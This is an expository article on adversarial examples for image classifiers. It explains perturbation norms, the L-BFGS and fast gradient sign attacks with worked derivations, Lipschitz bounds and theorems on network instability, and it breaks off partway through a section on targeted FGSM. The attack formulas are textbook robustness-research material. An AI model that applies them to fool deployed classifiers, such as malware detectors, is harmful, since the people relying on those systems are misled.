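# Adversarial example generation for deep networks: single-step gradient attacks, minimal-perturbation attacks and Bayesian optimisation attacks

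## Adversarial examples and how attacks on classifiers are described

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard examples are photographs. Lecture notes from an MIT course, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), show a picture of a pig that a neural network labels as an airliner after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. It also occurs in simpler models, such as decision trees and logistic regression. A classifier may still misread an altered picture after someone prints and photographs it.

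Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial examples. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, a network trained in the usual way labels 94.78% of test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

An attack is a method for finding adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Attacks based on Bayesian optimisation need no access to the inside of the network; they fit a statistical model to the network's outputs so far and use it to choose the next input to try. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies all of these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model. Poisoning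 attacks instead corrupt the training data or the model itself.

### Scores, margins and gradients

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its output is a list of scores, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments, and the course slides *Attacking Neural Networks* describe all of them:

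- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels, so 784 numbers per image.
- CIFAR-10: colour pictures of vehicles and animals in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels, so 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks often take them at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives a picture of a cat the scores cat 3.1, dog 2.6 and frog −1.0, the margin is 0.5. If an attacker lowers the cat score by 0.3 and raises the dog score by 0.3, the margin becomes −0.1 and the label changes to dog. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. "Margin" can also mean a distance in input space. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines the "decision margin" as the distance from an input to the boundary.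 The two quantities can differ greatly, because a network whose scores change steeply with the input can have a large score margin very close to the boundary.

Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the cat example, the attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.62 to 0.47, which raises the loss from 0.48 to 0.75.

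Mądry and colleagues describe training as adjusting the network's parameters to make this loss small on fixed images, and an attack as adjusting the image to make the loss large while the parameters stay fixed. Each uses its own gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each parameter or each colour value in the image changes. Backpropagation computes both. AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, has about 60 million parameters according to lecture slides from Hacettepe University (2017), so the gradient used to train it has about 60 million entries. The gradient used to attack it has 150,528, one for each colour value in the input image.

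### How large is a perturbation?

The perturbation δ is the altered input minus the original, entry by entry. Researchers measure its size with one of four norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that changed (it is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count). The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. The table gives all four for a perturbation of four numbers and for two ways of altering a CIFAR-10 image.

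| Norm | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | All 3,072 entries change by 8/255 | One entry changes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 0.7 | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 0.031 | 1 |

The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a 0 to 1 scale, so the limit lets an attack change each value by at most eight levels. The attack must also keep every value between 0 and 1, which it normally does by clipping, so 1.02 becomes 1.

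The last two columns of the table show that the norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. The single altered entry is about 32 times as large as the other perturbation in ℓ∞, but smaller in ℓ2. Protection in one norm may not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to changes spread thinly over the whole image may be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few places.

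All four norms are rough proxies for whether a person would see the same thing. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel value a lot but leaves the content the same. In malware detection, the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still does its damage. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting highly limited for these reasons but still recommend working on it. The setting is precise enough to test, and a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though a model that withstands the small changes may still fail under realistic ones.

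### Two problems an attack can solve

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) present the two standard formulations together in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. L denotes the loss, y the correct label and ‖δ‖ the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm.

1. Fixed budget: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
2. Minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the predicted label at x + δ being different from y.

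The number ε is the perturbation budget. FGSM addresses the first problem and DeepFool the second. Solving either problem exactly is usually infeasible for deep networks, so practical attacks return approximations. In the first problem, a higher loss makes a wrong label more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so an attacker who has used the whole budget still has to check whether the label changed.

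A solution to the second problem carries more information. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly whatever perturbation of size up to ε an attacker adds. If the smallest label-changing perturbation is known for every test input, then

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs whose smallest label-changing perturbation is larger than ε) ÷ (number of inputs).

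Running a minimum-norm attack once on each test image gives the whole curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. For example, suppose a network already misreads one of five test images, which counts as a distance of 0, and the smallest label-changing perturbations for the other four have ℓ∞ sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. Its accuracy is 4/5 without an attack, 3/5 at ε = 0.015, 2/5 at 8/255, 1/5 at 0.1, and zero from 0.12 onwards. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve and has to be repeated at different budgets to recover the rest, which Dong and colleagues do with a binary search on ε for each image. The full curve is useful because they found that which of two defended networks looks more robust can depend on the budget.

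Attacks are approximate and may miss the smallest adversarial perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it. As of April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budget 8/255 had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% robust accuracy, which is the share of images on which the attacks tried so far fail.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

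An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. A malware author's target is "benign", since only a change from "malicious" to "benign" is useful. On ImageNet, an untargeted success can mean less than a targeted one. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that an untargeted attack may only turn a Siberian husky into an Alaskan malamute, a confusion many people would share. For a given input, the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label is at least as large as the smallest that produces any wrong label, and usually larger.

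Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A score-based attack receives the score or probability of every class, while a hard-label attack (which many papers call "decision-based") receives only the predicted class. For one CIFAR-10 image, a white-box attacker can compute a gradient of 3,072 numbers, a score-based attacker receives ten scores, and a hard-label attacker receives one label.

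The attack method depends on what access the attacker has. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual score-based attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes a change within the perturbation budget, reads the scores, and repeats until the margin is no longer positive or the allowed number of queries runs out. An attacker who sees only labels can't track progress this way, because the margin can shrink from 0.4 to 0.01 without changing the label. According to *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), hard-label attacks therefore usually start from an image that already has the desired wrong label and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that score-based attacks are generally stronger than hard-label attacks. In a transfer attack, which needs few queries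 or none, the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with full access, and tries the result on the real one. This works often enough that researchers treat transfer attacks as a separate category.

In black-box work, a query is one input submitted to the network. Some white-box benchmarks, including that of Scionis and colleagues, count each forward or backward pass as a query, so query counts from the two literatures are not comparable.

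Black-box access is closer to what someone attacking an online service would have. But Carlini and colleagues advise judging a defence by assuming that the attacker knows everything about it, a rule borrowed from cryptography. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, and the details of a defence tend not to stay secret.

### Noise, ordinary errors and meaningless images

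Petersen and Zech give a definition strict enough to separate adversarial examples from their neighbours. They compare the classifier with a "ground truth", which stands for how a person would label the input and which includes an extra category for images that show nothing relevant. An altered input x + δ is an adversarial example to x if δ is small, if a person would put both inputs in the same meaningful class, and if the classifier is right about x and wrong about x + δ. (Usage varies on the last condition. Some papers accept any change of label, even when the original was already wrong.)

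Random noise can meet these conditions, but Mądry and colleagues report that it causes misclassification only a small fraction of the time, whereas perturbations along a calculated direction often cause it. Random testing is therefore a poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

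An ordinary error is an unaltered natural input that the classifier gets wrong. Petersen and Zech show that ordinary errors and adversarial examples can each occur without the other. A classifier can be right about every input that the data source could produce and still have adversarial examples, because a photograph with a calculated pattern added is no longer something a camera would produce, though a person can still label it. A classifier that makes ordinary errors may also have no adversarial examples within a given perturbation limit, if all its errors lie far from the inputs it gets right.

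Meaningless images also fall outside the definition, because they have no correct label to begin with. Mądry and colleagues show images of pure random noise after one gradient step towards the class "airplane". The network assigned many of them to that class with at least 50% confidence, though a person sees static both before and after the step.

### A classifier small enough to attack by hand

Consider a classifier with four inputs and two classes, positive and negative. It has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and a constant b, and computes a single score:

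w·x + b = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄ + b.

The label is positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below. The input in question has a score of 0.4, and its correct label is positive. If the negative class has a fixed score of zero, the margin is also 0.4. The decision boundary is the flat surface on which w·x + b = 0. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w at every point, and its gradient with respect to the weights is x. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the inputs can take any value, so they don't need clipping.

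A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The attacker needs a change of −0.4 to reach the boundary, and any further decrease flips the label. Adding 0.1 to every input raises the score to 0.5, which is farther from the boundary. Changing only the fourth input can reach the boundary, but it takes an increase of 0.8 because that input's weight is only −0.5. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any input, so changing all four inputs by the same amount counts the same as changing one, while the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.

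## In what sense a neural network is discontinuous

The four-input classifier has the same gradient at every input, but deep networks do not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks learn input-output mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". They based this claim on the examples they found for classifiers of digits and photographs, which they named "adversarial examples". Taken literally, the claim is wrong about those classifiers, because their scores are continuous functions of the input. The scores may still change very quickly over short distances, and it is hard to measure how quickly.

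### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues set themselves a targeted minimum-norm problem. They chose a wrong label t and looked for the perturbation δ of smallest Euclidean length for which the network labels x + δ as t. Since the predicted label alone gives an optimiser nothing to follow, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

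The loss is small when the network gives t a high probability, and c sets the penalty for a longer perturbation. A very large c makes it best to leave the image unchanged, while a very small c allows almost any change that raises the probability of t.

For each value of c, they solved this problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within set limits. They then used a line search to look for the c that produced the target label with the least change. They wrote that they wanted the minimum c, but because c multiplies the length in the printed formula, the largest c that still works gives the shortest successful perturbation. The result is an approximation because a network's loss is not convex, or bowl-shaped, as it would need to be for the procedure to give the exact answer.

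The attack found a close adversarial example for every image tested. Distortion here is the root mean square change per entry, which is the Euclidean length of the change divided by the square root of the number of entries. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 colour levels. For an input with 150,528 entries, that is a Euclidean length of about 2.5.

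For each network in the MNIST experiments, the table gives the average distortion at which the attack caused the network to misclassify every training image, and the network's error rate when random Gaussian noise replaced the attack. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Network | Error, unaltered images | Distortion for 100% error | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 |
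|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

On the network with two layers of 100 units, calculated distortions averaging 0.058 caused 100% error, while noise of 0.1 caused none. Even noise of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left 51% accuracy. The noise of 0.1 has a Euclidean length of about 2.8, compared with 1.6 for the calculated distortions. But the noise spreads over 784 directions, so its component along any one direction chosen beforehand is typically only about 0.1, whereas the attack puts its whole length into a direction that changes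 the label.

The linear classifiers in the table are a problem for the claim about discontinuity. Their scores change at a constant rate, yet the one with the least weight decay needed about as little distortion to be fooled as the deep networks did. This fits the later argument that linear behaviour causes adversarial examples.

### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested each network on the images made for the others. The two networks with two hidden layers misread none of the unaltered training images, so their errors came from the perturbations. Their error rates ranged from 2% to 48%, depending on which network the attack had used. Images made for the linear classifier with the most weight decay caused the highest rates, and also had the largest perturbations. Some of the other error rates are not evidence of transfer. For example, that linear classifier misread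 21.1% of the images made for the 100-unit network, but it already misread 21.2% of the unaltered images.

To test whether transfer depends on shared training data, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and made adversarial examples from the test images. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unmodified test images. Examples made for a network trained on one half raised the error of networks trained on the other half to between 5.1% and 8.2%. When the researchers lengthened the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same size gave an error below 3%. Weak transfer at the shorter length is unsurprising, because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary of the network it targets, and another network's boundary may lie slightly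 farther away.

### Labels jump, but scores do not

The predicted label is discontinuous. Along a path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog, the label has to switch somewhere, and it has no intermediate values. Liu and Hansen (2025) point out in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* that this is true of any classifier that gives more than one label on a connected set of inputs. That includes the linear classifiers above and would include a perfect classifier, so this discontinuity can't explain why deep networks have adversarial examples.

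A standard network's scores are continuous functions of its input. The network alternates linear maps with continuous functions such as the sigmoid or the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Linear maps are also continuous, and composing continuous functions gives a continuous function. The change in every score therefore shrinks to zero as the perturbation does.

Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, class two types of network as intrinsically discontinuous: quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to a few levels, and spiking networks, which compute with discrete pulses. They also trained networks with the Heaviside function, which is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Szegedy and colleagues did not study any of these types.

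A continuous function can still be steep, and the usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant. It is written L, like the loss, and is the smallest number for which

‖change in the scores‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

for every input and every perturbation, with both lengths Euclidean. If L is finite, the scores are continuous. Szegedy and colleagues derived a finite upper bound on L themselves, so "fairly discontinuous" is best read as "very steep".

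### Bounding the steepness layer by layer

A layer with a rectifier computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Changing the input from x to x + δ changes Wx + b by Wδ. The rectifier never enlarges the difference between two numbers, so the layer's output changes by at most ‖Wδ‖. This is at most ‖W‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector (its largest singular value). Each later layer can stretch the change by at most its own factor, so the product of the layers' factors is an upper bound on L.

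For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues published factors of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The convolutional factors multiply to about 15,900 and the fully connected factors to about 50, so the bound is about 790,000.

Even this leaves out some stretching, such as the factors from AlexNet's normalisation layers. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, can also enlarge a difference when the windows overlap, as they do in AlexNet, because one changed value can alter several outputs. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that it never does. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) corrects this with a factor of √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share an entry.

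### From steepness to a guaranteed distance

A bound on L gives a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. Suppose a perturbation changes the score of the correct class by a and the score of another class by b. The gap between the two scores changes by a − b. For a given Euclidean length of the pair (a, b), this difference is largest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it is then √2 times that length. The length is at most L‖δ‖, so the margin can fall by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The correct label therefore survives every perturbation shorter than

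margin ÷ (√2·L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this guarantee and used it to train networks with larger guaranteed distances. During training they add √2·L times the desired distance to the score of every wrong class, so the correct class's score has to exceed the others by at least that much.

The guarantee is useless for AlexNet because it doesn't cover any altered image stored in the usual format. With a margin of 10 and the bound of 790,000, it covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to a stored image, which moves one colour value by a single level out of 255, has a length of 0.0039, about 440 times as much.

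The formula also gives a lower bound on L from a known adversarial example. If an image has a margin of 10 and an adversarial example at a distance of 2.5, L must be at least 10 ÷ (√2 × 2.5), or about 2.8, which is far below 790,000.

### Why a large bound proves little

Szegedy and colleagues warned that a small bound rules out adversarial examples but a large one doesn't establish that they exist. One reason is that the bound multiplies the layers' worst cases, which may not occur together. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two non-negative inputs by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the opposite. Each layer can stretch a vector tenfold, so the bound is 100, but together they return the inputs unchanged and L is 1.

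Even the exact value of L can mislead. Multiplying every score by 1,000 also multiplies L by 1,000 but changes no labels. Von Berg and colleagues therefore regard L on its own as uninformative about a classifier, though rescaling does not change the ratio of margin to L. The network may also be steepest at a point far from any realistic image, or in a direction that raises all the scores together without changing the margin.

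Proving that an adversarial example exists requires examining the network near the image. Petersen and Zech give a sufficient condition for a two-class network with rectifiers, whose score is linear within each of many regions. Dividing the size of the score by the length of its gradient gives the distance to the nearest point where the score would be zero if it stayed linear. If the image's linear region and the region where a person would give the same label both extend beyond that distance in every direction, an adversarial example lies just past that point.

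### How steep networks are in practice

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large networks. According to *LiST* (2026), the product over the layers is still the usual upper bound. Researchers can also bound L from below by measuring the local slope, the largest rate at which a tiny perturbation of a particular input can change the scores.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, did both for the convolutional layers of AlexNet, using a different trained copy. The product of the layers was 2,510, and the largest local slope at 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44. Across a million pairs of different photographs, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.0073. Comparing natural images greatly understates what a calculated perturbation can do, because the steepest direction differs from one photograph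 to the next and the output changes that fast only over short distances. When the researchers moved 50 images along their steepest directions, a relative change of roughly 1% was enough to change AlexNet's label.

The gap is far larger in deeper networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the product for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest slope they measured. To check for much steeper places between the images, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in the smaller ResNet18 and measured the slopes at a million blends of them. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two inputs, where they could sample the whole input space densely, the steepest places lay near the decision boundary.

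| Network | Measured by | Layer product ÷ largest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| Toy classifier with two inputs | Khromov and Singh | 2.7 |
| Small convolutional network | Tsuzuku and colleagues | about 40 |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | Zou and colleagues | about 1,700 |
| ResNet50 | Khromov and Singh | about 10⁴⁰ |

Tsuzuku and colleagues also estimated what weakens their guarantee. On an ordinarily trained network, the layer product accounted for a factor of 39.9, by far the largest. Using one value of L for all inputs instead of a local one accounted for a factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest perturbation that DeepFool found was a factor of 1.82. Together, these factors make the guaranteed distance about 80 times smaller than that perturbation.

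The product method gives no bound on the slope of a vision transformer. The attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the slope can grow without limit as the inputs grow. Vision transformers are still continuous, and their slope stays finite over the limited range of pixel values.

Newer methods focus on the neighbourhood of a single input. *CLEVER*, a 2018 method reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), samples gradients near the input to estimate how fast the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score can shrink. It then divides each gap by its estimated rate and takes the smallest result. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this figure, and neither do directions that raise all the scores together. But sampling can miss the steepest point, so the figure is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

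*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes guaranteed upper bounds on a network's local steepness. It compares a conventionally trained network with one trained for robustness, at Euclidean radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The bounds corresponded to how often each network failed under a multi-step gradient attack of the same radius. Local steepness is therefore informative about robustness, even though the layer product for a whole deep network is not.

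### Are adversarial examples like the rational numbers?

Szegedy and colleagues ended by asking how a network can do well on new images if nearly every one of them has an adversarial example next to it. They suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability but are "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A rational number, or fraction, lies between any two numbers, however close, but a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational.

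For a network with continuous scores, the comparison with the rational numbers is not literally true. Suppose a wrong class leads at some altered image by an amount m greater than zero. By the distance guarantee, no further change shorter than m ÷ (√2·L) can remove that lead. The altered image therefore sits inside a ball of misclassified inputs, and random noise has a nonzero chance of landing in it. The rational numbers contain no comparable region, because every interval also includes irrational numbers. Likewise, a correctly classified image with a positive margin has a ball around it that contains no adversarial examples. If adversarial examples were dense, some would lie arbitrarily close to that image.

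Liu and Hansen describe a function that gives each rational number the label matching its sign and each irrational number the opposite label, so every interval contains both labels. No network with continuous scores can reproduce this function.

The balls in this argument could be tiny, but the transfer experiment suggests that the misclassified regions are not. When Szegedy and colleagues lengthened their perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, each network still misclassified 100% of the examples made for it, which would not happen if those examples were isolated points. The suggestion still holds in part, since misclassified regions lie close to nearly every test image and random noise rarely hits them. Later theorems on high-dimensional space show how ordinary solid regions can have both properties.

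### Theorems on instability

Stable and accurate networks exist in principle. Liu and Hansen proved that, for any labelling of a bounded set of inputs and any chosen distance, some network correctly classifies every point farther than that distance from the true boundary between classes. Petersen and Zech showed that, for a finite training set with two classes, some network labels every training image correctly and has no adversarial example within half the distance between the two closest images of opposite classes. The width of their network grows in proportion to the number of training images times the number of entries per image. Neither result shows that training would find such a network.

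Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, argue that standard training can't find a stable and accurate network. They proved that for certain two-class problems, every rectifier network of a given size gives wrong outputs arbitrarily close to some of its training or test points, even though a stable and accurate network of another size exists for the same data. The perturbations that cause these errors change at most two input entries. Since the theorem covers every network of that size, they conclude that neither more data nor adversarial training can help while the size stays fixed.

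The conditions of the theorem make it hard to apply to image classifiers. It proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that recognising photographs is one of them. It also requires the number of training and test points to exceed a constant times P^(3/2), where P is the product of the hidden layers' widths after adding one to each. P^(3/2) is about a million for two hidden layers of 100 units and about 3 × 10²² for five layers of 1,000 units. The theorem guarantees that the alternative network is stable only within a distance that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of points, so ten times as many points make that distance 10,000 times shorter.

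von Berg and colleagues reach a less pessimistic result, in which the number of parameters matters. They replace L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which makes sense even for networks whose scores jump. They proved that a classifier that fits n training examples almost perfectly with only about n parameters is very likely to have a short average distance. A long one requires on the order of n × d parameters, where d is the number of entries per input. For MNIST, n × d is about 47 million, but the theorem describes a rate of growth and not a threshold, and d may be much smaller if real images vary in only a few ways. The proof assumes that the inputs are spread out roughly as in a Gaussian distribution, and that even the best classifier of the type considered makes some errors.

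Their experiments fit the theory. They trained networks of increasing width to at least 99% accuracy on the training images, then enlarged a perturbation of each image until the predicted label changed. On CIFAR-10 the average perturbation size at which this happened grew with width before levelling off, although the fully connected networks reached only about 50% accuracy on test images. On MNIST it also grew with width in the Heaviside networks, whose scores are actually discontinuous.

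## Single-step gradient attacks

The L-BFGS attack is slow because it solves a series of optimisation problems for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced that search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a formula that uses the gradient only once. FGSM addresses the fixed-budget problem, in which the attacker raises the loss as far as possible without changing any input entry by more than ε. They derived the formula by treating the loss as a linear function of the input near the original image.

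### Deriving the sign step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as entry i rises. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ. The attacker therefore only has to make g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. If gᵢ is zero, the choice makes no difference and the usual convention leaves the entry alone. The solution is

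δ = ε·sign(g),

and the linearised loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, or ε‖g‖₁.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so an input entry that barely affects the loss moves as far as the one that affects it most. The extra movement doesn't increase the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any entry. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the step. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print the formula without the sign, which gives a different attack whose step size depends on the scale of the loss.

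In the four-input classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), the correct label is positive and the score is 0.4. The loss rises as the score falls, so g points in the direction of −w and its signs are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.1, the step is

δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1).

The four changes lower the score by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, a total of 0.4, which puts the input on the decision boundary. Any larger ε produces the wrong label. The Euclidean length of the step is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. Of the 16 ways to move each of the four inputs up or down by 0.1, only this one reaches the boundary. The average effect of all 16 on the score is zero, which is why random noise is a poor attack.

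### Budgets in other norms

Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε, because for a fixed length of δ, g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. An ℓ1 budget limits the total absolute change across all entries. Each unit of change to entry i can raise g·δ by |gᵢ|, so the best step puts the whole budget into the entry with the largest |gᵢ|.

| Budget | Best step | Rise in linearised loss | Step on the toy classifier, ε = 0.1 | Fall in its score |
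|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.40 |
| ℓ2 | ε·g ÷ ‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (−0.085, 0.043, −0.021, 0.021) | 0.23 |
| ℓ1 | ±ε on the entry with the largest absolute gradient | ε‖g‖∞ | (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.20 |

The third column follows a general rule. The dual of a norm assigns to a vector g the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has size 1 in the original norm. The largest possible rise in the linearised loss is therefore ε times the dual norm of g. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute entries, and its dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For any p from 2 upwards, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the step as

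δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| ÷ ‖g‖q)^(q−1).

At p = 2, the exponent is 1, which gives the rescaled gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the formula becomes FGSM. In the toy classifier, the largest weight is four times the smallest. The input with the largest weight therefore moves four times as far as the input with the smallest under ℓ2, about 1.6 times as far under ℓ4 and equally far under ℓ∞.

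A budget of 0.1 allows a different set of steps in each norm, so the last column of the table can't be used to rank the attacks. The sign step has a Euclidean length of 0.2 and lowers the score by 0.40, while a gradient rescaled to the same length would lower it by 0.47. Mehouachi and Jabari show that the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the rescaled gradient is ‖g‖₁ ÷ (‖g‖₂√d), where d is the number of entries in the gradient g. Here the cosine is 0.85, an angle of about 31°. It would be 1 if all the entries had the same magnitude, and 1/√d if only one were nonzero.

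Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, found that a single-entry step, which moved the most sensitive colour value of each CIFAR-10 image by 64/255, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, from 94.37% to 92.88%. A sign step, which changes every colour value by 8/255, lowered it to 50.72%, but its absolute changes add up to 96.4, compared with 0.25 for the single-entry step.

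### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model whose probability of the positive class depends only on the score w·x + b. Moving the score further towards the wrong class always raises the loss, and the sign step moves it as far as the budget allows because the score is linear in the input. An input therefore keeps its correct label under every perturbation within the budget if its margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁, and running FGSM on each test image gives the true robust accuracy.

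The loss itself is still curved. On the toy classifier, the linear approximation gives exactly the right direction but slightly underestimates the increase in logistic loss, predicting a rise from 0.513 to 0.674 when the loss actually rises to 0.693.

With three or more classes, FGSM can miss an adversarial example even when every score is linear. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, but moving towards just one of them may be the easiest way to change the label. An exact attack on a linear model would take a separate sign step towards each wrong class and check whether any step changes the label.

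In a deep network, the gradient also changes along the step. A network with rectifiers is linear only within small regions of the input space, so the gradient at the original image applies only to the region containing that image. A full sign step has a Euclidean length of ε√d, or about 12 for an ImageNet input at ε = 8/255, which is nearly five times the average length of the L-BFGS perturbations that fooled AlexNet.

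A score that depends on a single number shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that moving the input up by δ gives the score

0.4 − 10δ + 20·max(0, δ − 0.05).

The score at δ = 0 is 0.4, which is positive, so the classification is correct. The slope there is −10, so a linear approximation predicts a score of −0.6 after a step of 0.1. But the rectifier switches on at 0.05 and reverses the slope, so the score is back at 0.4 after the full step. A step of 0.05 would have lowered the score to −0.1 and changed the label. Because FGSM always uses the whole budget, it can step past an adversarial example and fail at a larger ε after succeeding at a smaller one.

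### Targets, valid pixels and cost

To aim for a chosen wrong class t, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with t as the label and steps in the opposite direction:

δ = −ε·sign(gradient of L(x, t)).

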